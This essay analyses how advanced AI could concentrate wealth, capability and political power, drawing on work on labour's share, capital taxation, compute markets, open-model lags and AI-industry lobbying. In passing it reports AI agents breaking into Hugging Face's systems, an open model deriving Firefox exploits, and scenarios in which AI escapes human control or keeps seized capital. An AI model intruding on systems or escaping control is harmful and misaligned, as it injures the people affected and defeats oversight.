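People may also keep buying things because a human makes them. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that listeners want podcasts by real people, mistakes included, and that a robot's gift will never impress a lover as much as something a person made. He also points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, while kinds of work nobody had imagined appeared. That history is encouraging, but the new jobs existed because machines couldn't do them, while his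 point about human-made goods would hold even if machines could do everything.

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as automation makes ordinary goods cheap, people have more left to spend, and they spend it on what he calls the relational sector. This is work where the person is part of what the customer pays for, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft. He cites research attributing over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. Starbucks could automate nearly all of its coffee-making, but after trying fewer workers it decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

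Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy instead of one of many, and an AI-generated print 21% more. They apparently see AI art as something anyone could reproduce, however few copies exist. This is good evidence that human involvement can add value, but it doesn't show what share of their income people would spend on it. Imas claims only that labour will keep a substantial share of the economy, and accepts that the share may fall.

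The most careful reply comes from Trammell, who begins by making the opposing case stronger. In Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, and there is always one unit of human work per person. If prices reflect the value of one more unit, machine-made goods take about 88% of spending when there are 2 units of them per person, 48% when there are 5, and 1% when there are 10. Their share falls because they become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing. Nearly all spending then goes to people, even though their work adds little to anyone's satisfaction. A mild taste for human work could therefore keep labour's share of income high.

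Trammell doubts that it will, mainly because machines also make new things for people to want. In the podcast he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago who expected people to tire of horses, yurts and yoghurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. People did get richer, but they bought cars, medicines and phones, and singers still earn a tiny part of national income. For the same reason, he said the habits of today's rich are a poor guide to a richer future. Imas agreed that AI will do more than make existing goods cheaper.

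Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. People who go to a concert give up an evening they could spend on whatever machines offer, so they might turn down even a free ticket. And some wants may never be satisfied. Armies and advertisers want more than their rivals have, and a few very rich people may want to keep accumulating wealth for its own sake. If these people save more than everyone else, most spending will eventually reflect their tastes.

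Computing gives evidence for both sides. The number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold, yet computing's share of spending has fallen, according to research by the economist Chad Jones that Patel mentioned. That fits Imas's view. But Patel also pointed out that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though far more computing power is available and newer chips are better. AI has created new uses for chips fast enough to raise the price of old ones. Who is right depends largely on whether this continues, and Imas concedes that economists lack the data on demand to settle the question.

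Even a high labour share might not prevent concentration. If most spending on human work went to a few famous performers, typical wages could still become a very small part of the economy. Imas's argument therefore depends more on his examples of nurses and teachers than on singers.

### Would it matter who owned the machines?

Thompson also asks why anyone should mind who owns the robots if robots can meet every material desire. In *Dos Capital*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is similarly relaxed about inequality itself, and writes that he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a cure for ageing while someone else owned a galaxy. But he adds that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth becomes power, and quotes the investor Paul Graham, who can no longer say, as he used to, that tech billionaires don't buy political influence. Abundance would ease worries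 about living standards but do much less to ease worries about power, since more goods for everyone would not give everyone more say over the government.

Zvi's main objection is that Trammell and Patel assume too much. He agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but those premises include humans keeping control of vastly more capable AI, AI systems owning little or nothing, and courts protecting property of unlimited size. Thompson also finds it odd that such powerful AI would still obey the property laws of 2025. These doubts make it unlikely that anyone can predict who will own what in the 22nd century. They do less to weaken the claim that, in the nearer term, income will move from workers to owners while present laws still apply. They also offer no reassurance to people with little property, who would not gain if AI systems took capital from the rich and kept it.

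### What the figures show so far

Evidence that AI has already shifted income from labour to capital is weak. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. According to Trammell and Patel, it has recently reached 44% in the US nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government. Their figure for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Imas told Patel that accounting changes may explain the apparent fall in labour's share over the past 20 to 30 years, and cited a paper that found no fall under constant accounting rules. Even if the fall is real, much of it came before modern AI.

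Jobs data suggest the same thing. Imas said in June 2026 that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs was the highest since 2000. He also cited analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale in which any effect of AI on employment was hard to see, even among software engineers. Hiring of junior developers was growing a little more slowly than before. Employment could still change later, since employers may take years to reorganise work around a new technology. American telephone companies took about 20 years to replace their operators, and many of the women who lost those jobs ended up in worse-paid work.

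AI has already made some people extremely rich, including Greg Brockman through his stake in OpenAI. Such fortunes can break up old concentrations of wealth as well as create new ones, because they go to founders instead of the heirs of earlier fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end if AI systems become the entrepreneurs, because the people who already own the systems would also own the new companies.

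Patel observed that a few large technology companies make up much more of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, than they used to. This concentrates personal wealth less if millions of people own those companies through pension funds, and more if founders hold large blocks of shares. The developers of a technology also don't always capture most of its value. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who shipped goods, and only a small part went to the railways' builders and owners. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to users, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the profit. He thinks AI could look more like electricity if open models stay six to nine months behind the best ones.

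### Taxing capital

Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages. If wages became a small part of income, governments would need another source. Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They expect one traditional objection to such a tax to weaken, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. The objection that it discourages saving would get stronger, because growth that comes from accumulating machines slows when people save less.

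Capital would also become easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country takes most of a decade to accumulate twice as much as the high-tax one. If capital earns 100%, that takes less than a year. Robot factories also would not need skilled workers nearby, so investors could build them in almost any country, or perhaps at sea or in space. Large countries can now pressure tax havens. In 2010, for example, the United States threatened a 30% tax on US payments to foreign banks that hid Americans' accounts. But a haven with many factories that can build more factories might become too powerful to pressure in this way.

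Albrecht argues that global coordination would not be enough, because savers can also escape a tax by saving less. If they require a 4% return after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means capital has to earn 8% before tax. They therefore save less until capital is scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have fewer machines, and their wages fall. In this model the lost wages are larger than the tax revenue, so workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

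The conclusion depends on savers refusing returns below 4%, however rich they become. If some people accumulate wealth for its own sake, as Trammell suggests, they might go on saving at a lower return. The argument is also weaker under full automation. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages no longer depend on how much capital there is, so a capital tax would slow growth without lowering wages. The danger to workers is greatest before full automation, when machines replace people easily but most families still live on wages.

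Several critics would rather tax consumption. The economist Tom Holden, whom Zvi discusses, argues that inequality in consumption is what matters, and that taking capital reduces investment. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Trammell and Patel accept this in a note they added in January 2026, but they reply that the tax would leave ownership concentrated. A billionaire who spends little but controls a great deal would pay little tax, so a consumption tax could keep everyone comfortable while doing almost nothing about concentrated power.

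Taxing land and other natural resources avoids both problems with taxing capital, since landlords can't move their land abroad or produce less of it. But such a tax can't raise more than the resources earn, which today is about 5% of world income. That might still be plenty to maintain living standards, because in an economy ten times as large, 5% of income would equal half of today's world income. Zvi similarly argues that a very small tax could support everyone, provided people still control the government and can collect it. He strongly opposes wealth taxes now, including a 2026 California proposal to tax founders' unsold shares in startups, because he expects the founders to leave.

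Imas worries that people who live on a public income would depend on whoever controls it. He sees an advantage in universal basic capital, which would give each citizen shares, though whoever chooses the companies could choose badly. Trammell suggested that the government buy the shares with money from a broad tax, which would avoid seizing one famous company. Owning shares would protect people's incomes better than a cheque that the next government could cancel, but it would give them little say over the companies if founders kept most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta.

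## How AI could concentrate the ability to get things done

Wealth and the ability to get things done don't always go together. Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, directed 130,000 people on a general's pay. An heir with a billion dollars in bonds may direct almost nobody. To build anything, he would have to find skilled people, pay them and keep them willing to work. AI offers a kind of skilled labour that its users can copy, run day and night, and stop when they like. The wealthiest people will not necessarily control most of it.

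Commanding AI labour requires a capable model, enough computing power (or compute) to run it, and the right to decide what it works on. A small shareholder in an AI company has a claim on the profits but can't decide what the models do, while an official who runs a government AI programme may direct a million copies of a model without owning any shares.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe a possible future in which a few AI companies hold great power without concentrating wealth. World output in 2045 is $672 trillion. Four AI companies have together automated about 6% of the economy and take in $10 trillion each, but competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each earns only $100 billion. Investors do badly, and wealth inequality may fall. Goldstein and Salib still expect these companies to be immensely powerful, which makes sense if they run the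 systems that do 6% of the world's work.

### How a small group could get ahead

80,000 Hours points out that Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run. A small group with a large AI workforce could work on that scale without so many people's cooperation. Hadshar expects companies might automate junior office jobs first, which would leave more managers, each overseeing many AI agents. If AI later replaced the managers too, a handful of people could direct the whole organisation.

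AI would concentrate the ability to get things done only if some groups had much better AI workers than others, or many more of them. If everyone could hire the same AI workers cheaply, a charity with ten staff could do legal work that now takes a large firm, and small groups everywhere would narrow the gap with big institutions.

Some groups already have access to better models than others. Companies use some models internally without releasing them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, as unreleased. It also records that Musk's xAI offered Grok 4.3 Beta in April 2026 only through its own products, so other companies couldn't build on it. Neither restriction gave anyone much power, but similar restrictions would matter more for a model that could do most office work. Stead and Hobbs write that a gap in access could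 open gradually, as one company or country improves faster than the rest, or suddenly, if someone steals a model or a government seizes it.

A lead could also become more valuable if AI systems did AI research and sped up progress. Suppose two companies improve along the same path, with one always four months behind. If the amount of work their AI systems can do doubles every year, the leader's systems can do 26% more at any moment. If it doubles every month, they can do 16 times as much. The leader could use those four months to do things that nobody else could match or perhaps even detect.

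The lag itself gets longer only if something slows the follower down relative to the leader. The leader might outbid it for chips, hire away its researchers or keep new methods secret. The follower can shorten the lag by copying published methods and skipping experiments that failed. 80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that one company secures a lasting advantage this way, but also the possibility that runaway progress never starts, or ends soon enough for others to catch up.

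### Chips, factories and data centres

The market for AI hardware is much more concentrated than the market for models. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

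Nvidia's share may be the easiest of these to erode. It is measured by value, and Nvidia's profit margins are high, so the company probably sells a smaller share of the computing power. Google makes its own AI chips, and AMD and Intel are competing for Nvidia's customers. TSMC would be harder to replace, because many of the companies that design rival chips pay TSMC to make them, and a blockade of Taiwan would hurt them all. But TSMC has little control over what runs on a chip once it has shipped it.

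Cloud companies keep much more control because they rent out computing power and can raise the price or cut a customer off. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over competitors' models. But there are three large cloud companies, so a customer turned away by one can try the others.

Legal scholars disagree about how worrying this is. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies. Barnett (2026) replies that the big platforms face serious competition from one another and from specialist developers, and sees little basis for antitrust action yet. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models and accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated.

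### How long leads have lasted

The best AI models have not stayed ahead for long in recent years. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. But from February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

These figures count models, not companies, so they make the contest look more open than it was. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row from September 2024, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the margin of error on each score spanned more than ten points. Still, at least two companies were near the top, and neither had a clear lead.

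Open-weight models give more people a chance to catch up. Their developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when it would have roughly matched the leading model. The average lag was four months. This standard is generous because an open model counts as having caught up unless the older leader is significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher increases the lag to six months.

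The true lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In hacking and other cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, was six to seven months. Nearly all of these estimates are under a year, which is little time to entrench an advantage unless AI progress gets much faster.

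Open models can trail the best closed ones by only a few months and still be less capable. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI* that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. For many jobs, a model that matches older closed ones is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. They think newer open models can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its success.

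### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend toward natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive, while answering one more question with it is cheap. Railways are the standard example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between the same two towns costs a great deal and may add little.

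Goldstein and Salib reply that training is not very expensive compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to run ChatGPT, against more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to serve everyone, while two companies, each training its own model and serving half the users, would spend $7 billion in total. If the fixed cost were $5 billion and the running cost $1 billion, as might be the case for a railway, two companies would spend $11 billion instead of $6 billion. One firm is cheaper in both cases, so AI still fits the strict definition in this simple example. But the $1 billion saving in AI is small enough that a rival with a slightly better product, or one that suits some customers better, could survive.

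Training a model of a given quality also keeps getting cheaper. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost halves every eight months, so a company that waits two years pays an eighth as much. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a better model released 21 months later. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now use what DeepSeek learned.

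Customers have gained from this competition. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) for o3, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. According to Epoch's data, this drop took about four months, from o3's release in April 2025 to GPT-5's in August, though Goldstein and Salib say it took about eight.

Another worry is that popular products collect more data from users, improve faster and attract even more users, as social networks do. Goldstein and Salib think this feedback loop matters little now, because companies improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones, so, in their view, progress depends more on good problems than on many users. They think user data could become important again for physical jobs, such as an electrician's,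 where a model might have to learn by watching people work.

Their case is strong on the question they ask, whether one company will end up selling nearly all AI models, but weaker on whether everyone will have similar abilities. Falling costs make last year's model cheap, but the company that can afford next year's model still has abilities nobody else has. The second-best model may be worth very little in a race to find a flaw in a bank's software before the other side does.

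### Why cheap models may not be enough

Making an AI model free removes differences in access to the model, but not in the computing power needed to run it. As *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts it, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." If a company has enough chips to run a million copies of a free model and a campaign group can afford to run a hundred, the company has 10,000 times as much AI labour.

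The advantage of owning more compute depends on the task. Someone who wants to understand her tax bill or challenge an eviction needs one good AI adviser, and a thousand more would add little. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models within a year, so many people may be able to run such an adviser at home. But running many copies of a model helps with searching millions of lines of code, testing a hundred thousand possible drugs or writing individually to every voter in a country. For those tasks, cheap models could even increase the advantage of compute owners, who would no longer need to develop a good model or pay for one.

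Compute can also be rented, so its owners don't always decide what it does. With enough spare capacity and real competition between cloud companies, owning data centres might give little more power over others than owning lorries does. The rising rent for Nvidia's older H100 chips suggests there isn't much spare capacity yet. When compute is scarce, its owners can choose which customers to serve, and they may keep it for their own use instead.

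### How to recognise a durable lead

Leads in AI have been brief in the past few years, but a lasting one is still possible because progress could speed up. One company's lead would look lasting if it kept growing, measured in months, over several generations of models, even though the nearest rival had plenty of money and chips. A widening gap in test scores wouldn't be enough evidence, because that gap widens whenever everyone speeds up. If the lead in months grew on private tests as well as public ones, it would be hard to explain as luck or test preparation. Prices could help confirm it, because a company that could still charge far more than its running costs for a two-year-old capability would probably have no close competitor.

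Nothing like this has happened so far. On Epoch's index, open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, but AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell. Because these figures compare open models with closed ones, they could miss one closed company pulling away from the others. The most serious lead might not appear in public data, because a company that used its best model only for its own research would have no reason to publish the scores. Outside testers would need access to unreleased models to detect such a lead.

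### Sharing access, and the danger of misuse

Governments could try to spread these abilities by requiring developers to serve customers on equal terms, encouraging open models, or paying for computing power and sharing it with users such as researchers and small firms. Antimonopoly scholars have also proposed price regulation and a public AI developer.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public developer would help much. Private investors already spend enormous sums, and a state project would have to compete for the same chips and engineers, some of whom Meta has reportedly offered $100 million. They also think a little market power is useful, because companies take expensive risks only if they can profit for a while before others catch up. They would support a state-run lab for a specific goal that the market was unlikely to pursue. Their objection applies less to public compute, which doesn't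 have to produce the world's best model. A university could use it to run an existing open model on problems that no company would pay for. But the state would have to decide who gets the compute, and it could refuse its critics.

Wider access also extends to people who want to do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open model, could work out how to attack Firefox from its security fixes, which the developers publish before users receive the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, withholding public compute would do little to stop criminals, while defenders who have to check all their software could use a great deal of it.

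Access to open models is the hardest kind to revoke. A company can suspend a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards. AISI therefore calls the risk from openly releasing dangerous models persistent and irreversible. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such models can fend off millions of other attacks. A critic quoted in the same article responds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

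AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, if they have access to the best closed systems. Giving defenders this early access seems a better compromise for dangerous capabilities than releasing a model openly at once or keeping it inside one company. Hospitals, software maintainers and small countries would need access too, not just the developer's largest customers, and they would have only a few months to use it. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and a company or government that decides alone gains power over everyone who applies.

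## From wealth to political influence

Governments decide who may buy advanced chips, where companies can build data centres and which safety tests a developer must run. AI companies and their owners therefore have a lot at stake in politics, as banks and oil companies have for generations. They can try to influence these decisions by helping to elect officials, lobbying them, hiring their former staff, or funding research and advocacy. Some companies also have influence without spending money on politics, because governments depend on their investment, taxes or services.

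### What the money pays for

An American can give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, according to Cameron's *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (2026), so the largest donors give to super PACs instead. These mostly buy advertising and hire people to get voters to the polls. The donor hopes to change who wins, or at least to make the winner grateful. In the 2026 midterms Elon Musk spent about $445 million. More than $200 million of this went to help Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, according to NDTV's *Who Is Funding 2026 US Midterms?* Paxton lost. The $445 million was about 0.05% of Musk's fortune, which Mother Jones (2026) put at $830 billion in March. The same share for someone worth $1 million would be about $540.

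Very few people give on this scale. Cameron cites the research group OpenSecrets, which found that 1% of donors supplied 98% of donations to outside groups such as super PACs. The mix of large donors has changed since 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision let companies and unions spend freely on elections. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) finds that crypto has surged among the 40 largest midterm donors, while organised labour has disappeared from the list.

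Lobbying money pays for people with the time and knowledge to follow bills, draft amendments and explain a company's case to officials. Legislators with small staffs often find this help useful, especially if they already agree with the company. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied a 2004 US tax break on foreign profits and found that companies saved over $220 for each dollar they spent lobbying for it. But they chose a campaign that succeeded, so this return may not be typical. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington, including many on which nothing changed, and found only a modest tendency for the side with more resources to win.

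Companies hire former officials partly for their expertise and partly for the people they know. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the two effects by studying lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, these lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection.

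Funding research and advocacy buys support that looks independent. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same proposed regulations as the company, and in similar terms. The nonprofit may sincerely agree with its donor, but a regulator who reads both comments may think the two groups reached the same view independently. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, the network that wants stricter AI rules, on the condition that none of the money is spent on elections.

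A government may also give a company what it wants for fear of losing its business. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that this gives business a privileged position in every market economy, because officials need companies to invest but can't order them to. When Amazon invited bids for its second headquarters in 2017, it received 238 proposals, many with generous tax breaks. At a Harvard Kennedy School event, the law professor Julie Cohen compared the largest technology companies to a highway system or a water grid, because so much else depends on them. She also pointed out that some founders kept more than half the votes when their companies went public. This kind of influence can therefore belong to one person, whom other shareholders can't remove.

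### Do governments do what the rich want?

The best-known study of the question, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), covers 1,779 policy changes that American pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

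The views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and often get what they want only because richer people want it too.

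Bashir (2015) showed that Gilens and Page's near-zero coefficient for average citizens is unreliable. The preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans are so similar (their correlation is 0.78 even after correcting for survey error) that it is hard to tell whose views mattered. He simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, over half that of the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still gave an estimate of essentially zero in more than 20% of trials.

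Bashir also found that when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the affluent. When the two groups disagreed, each got its preferred outcome about equally often. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien later counted 185 proposals on which majorities of the two groups took opposite sides, and the rich won 53% of them.

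The critics are right that this evidence doesn't show that ordinary Americans have no say. It is also weak evidence about billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is closer to the income of a professional couple than to a billionaire's. Pollsters also ask about issues the public has heard of, while a company may care most about an obscure definition in a long bill.

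Donors get better access to officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. Each request described the members, at random, as donors or just as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Because the people and the meetings requested were otherwise similar, the difference must come from the word "donor". The experiment doesn't show that these meetings changed anyone's vote, and most offices offered no senior official to either group.

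### Why is there so little money in politics?

If money could easily buy policy, we would expect companies to spend far more on politics than they do. Gordon Tullock, whose contest formula appeared earlier, raised this puzzle in 1972. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, returned to it. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 1999 and 2000, when the federal government was spending about $1.8 trillion a year. Most political committees gave candidates much less than the law allowed. The paper also reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations affect legislators' votes. In three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or the effect ran against the donors' interests.

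"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) concludes that most political giving is a form of consumption. People donate because they care about politics and enjoy taking part, and they give more as they get richer. Most of the money in the 2000 U.S. elections came from individuals, usually in modest amounts.

That explanation fits 2026 less well, since so much of the money now comes from so few people, but the puzzle remains. OpenSecrets expected the midterms to cost a record $11.9 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk leads US midterm election donations with nearly $500 million*. That is about 0.04% of US GDP, compared with 0.03% in 2000.

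A simple calculation shows why it is a puzzle. A company should be willing to pay for a campaign if

Δp × V > cost

where V is what the decision is worth to the company and Δp is how much the campaign raises the chance of getting it. If a law would cost the company $10 billion, a $50 million campaign is worth paying for if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. AI companies are worth so much that even very weak influence would justify more spending than anyone has seen. The likeliest reason they hold back is that more money would achieve very little, or would provoke voters.

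Spending may be low even if money has a lot of influence, because companies leave the cost to one another. Suppose a $50 million campaign would lower the chance of the $10 billion law by five percentage points, which is worth $500 million to the industry. If 100 equal companies share the benefit, the campaign is worth $5 million to each, and none will pay for it alone. But a single company that would bear the whole cost of the law would pay for the campaign. A more concentrated industry should therefore find it easier to turn its money into influence, even if its total wealth stays the same.

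A threat can also work without much spending. Once a super PAC has ended one legislator's career, others may drop their bills even if it never buys another advertisement. A study that compares donations with votes would miss this effect. So the puzzle is strong evidence against the idea that anyone with enough money can buy any policy, but much weaker evidence against the idea that money buys access, delay and caution.

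### The AI industry's lobbying

AI companies' lobbying has grown very quickly from a low base. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $11 million in 2025, over ten times as much as in 2023. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). All three companies set spending records in the third quarter of 2026, but older technology companies still spent more.

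| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million |
| Apple | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million |

Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, Apple's from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, and the others from Infobae. The companies use different accounting rules, so small differences mean little. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports a combined total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which is higher than the sum of these filings. Either way, the amounts are tiny for the companies involved, given that Nvidia's market value alone is about $6 trillion.

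The companies want different things. Nvidia lobbied on export controls, among other issues. OpenAI sought antitrust protection so that competitors could share information, and discussed how the government should test advanced models for cyber risks. The bills Anthropic lobbied on included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip sales to China. Nvidia had spent months seeking permission for such sales. The companies have many bills to lobby on, because members of Congress have introduced at least 99 related to AI, according to POGO, and about half aim to reduce harms.

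### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a super PAC whose funders include Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, raised over $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $63 million on the elections, compared with about $54 million for Leading the Future, and that ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. Two of them, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, wrote state AI laws.

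Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown, so advertising may have more effect. They spent $50.7 million on these contests, including, by Sledge's count, $21.3 million on the New York primary that Alex Bores lost. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sledge and the experts he interviewed think the groups realised how unpopular AI had become. A super PAC that wants allies in Congress also has good reason to back candidates who will win anyway.

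Leading the Future helped Laurie Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary in North Carolina. Its Republican arm then spent more than $500,000 on her and on Aaron Flint in Montana, but both lost in November, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The $4.8 million supported Darline Graham, who lost the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's record of 41 winners out of 48, unless Stan's count covers only general election spending or includes Public First's Republicans, several of whom also lost.

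Many voters were hostile to AI by then. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes candidates in Texas and Ohio who beat Republicans after campaigning on unease about data centres. Most of these victories had other causes too. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Democrats also did well in places where AI was a minor issue.

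The two AI networks together spent about $117 million, roughly 1% of what the midterms cost. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent $166 million by itself. Leading the Future has money left over and says it will return in 2028.

### Where the industry won and where it lost

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by Wiener that would have made developers of very expensive models test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, also by Wiener and endorsed by Anthropic, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed Bores's law in December 2025 after changes that brought it closer to California's, and both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Leading the Future still spent millions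 against Bores in 2026. OpenAI says that Brockman's donations were personal and that outside groups don't speak for the company, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026*.

Anthropic may have supported the law because it already published safety plans, so a rule that made its competitors do the same would add little to its own work. It may also believe that the rule makes AI safer. Whatever its reasons, the companies that wanted no state rules failed to block them, and those willing to accept some rules helped to keep them light.

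In 2025, the industry's supporters in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, which gave opponents of state regulation some of what they wanted without a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the midterms, the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting a federal AI bill to override only weaker state laws.

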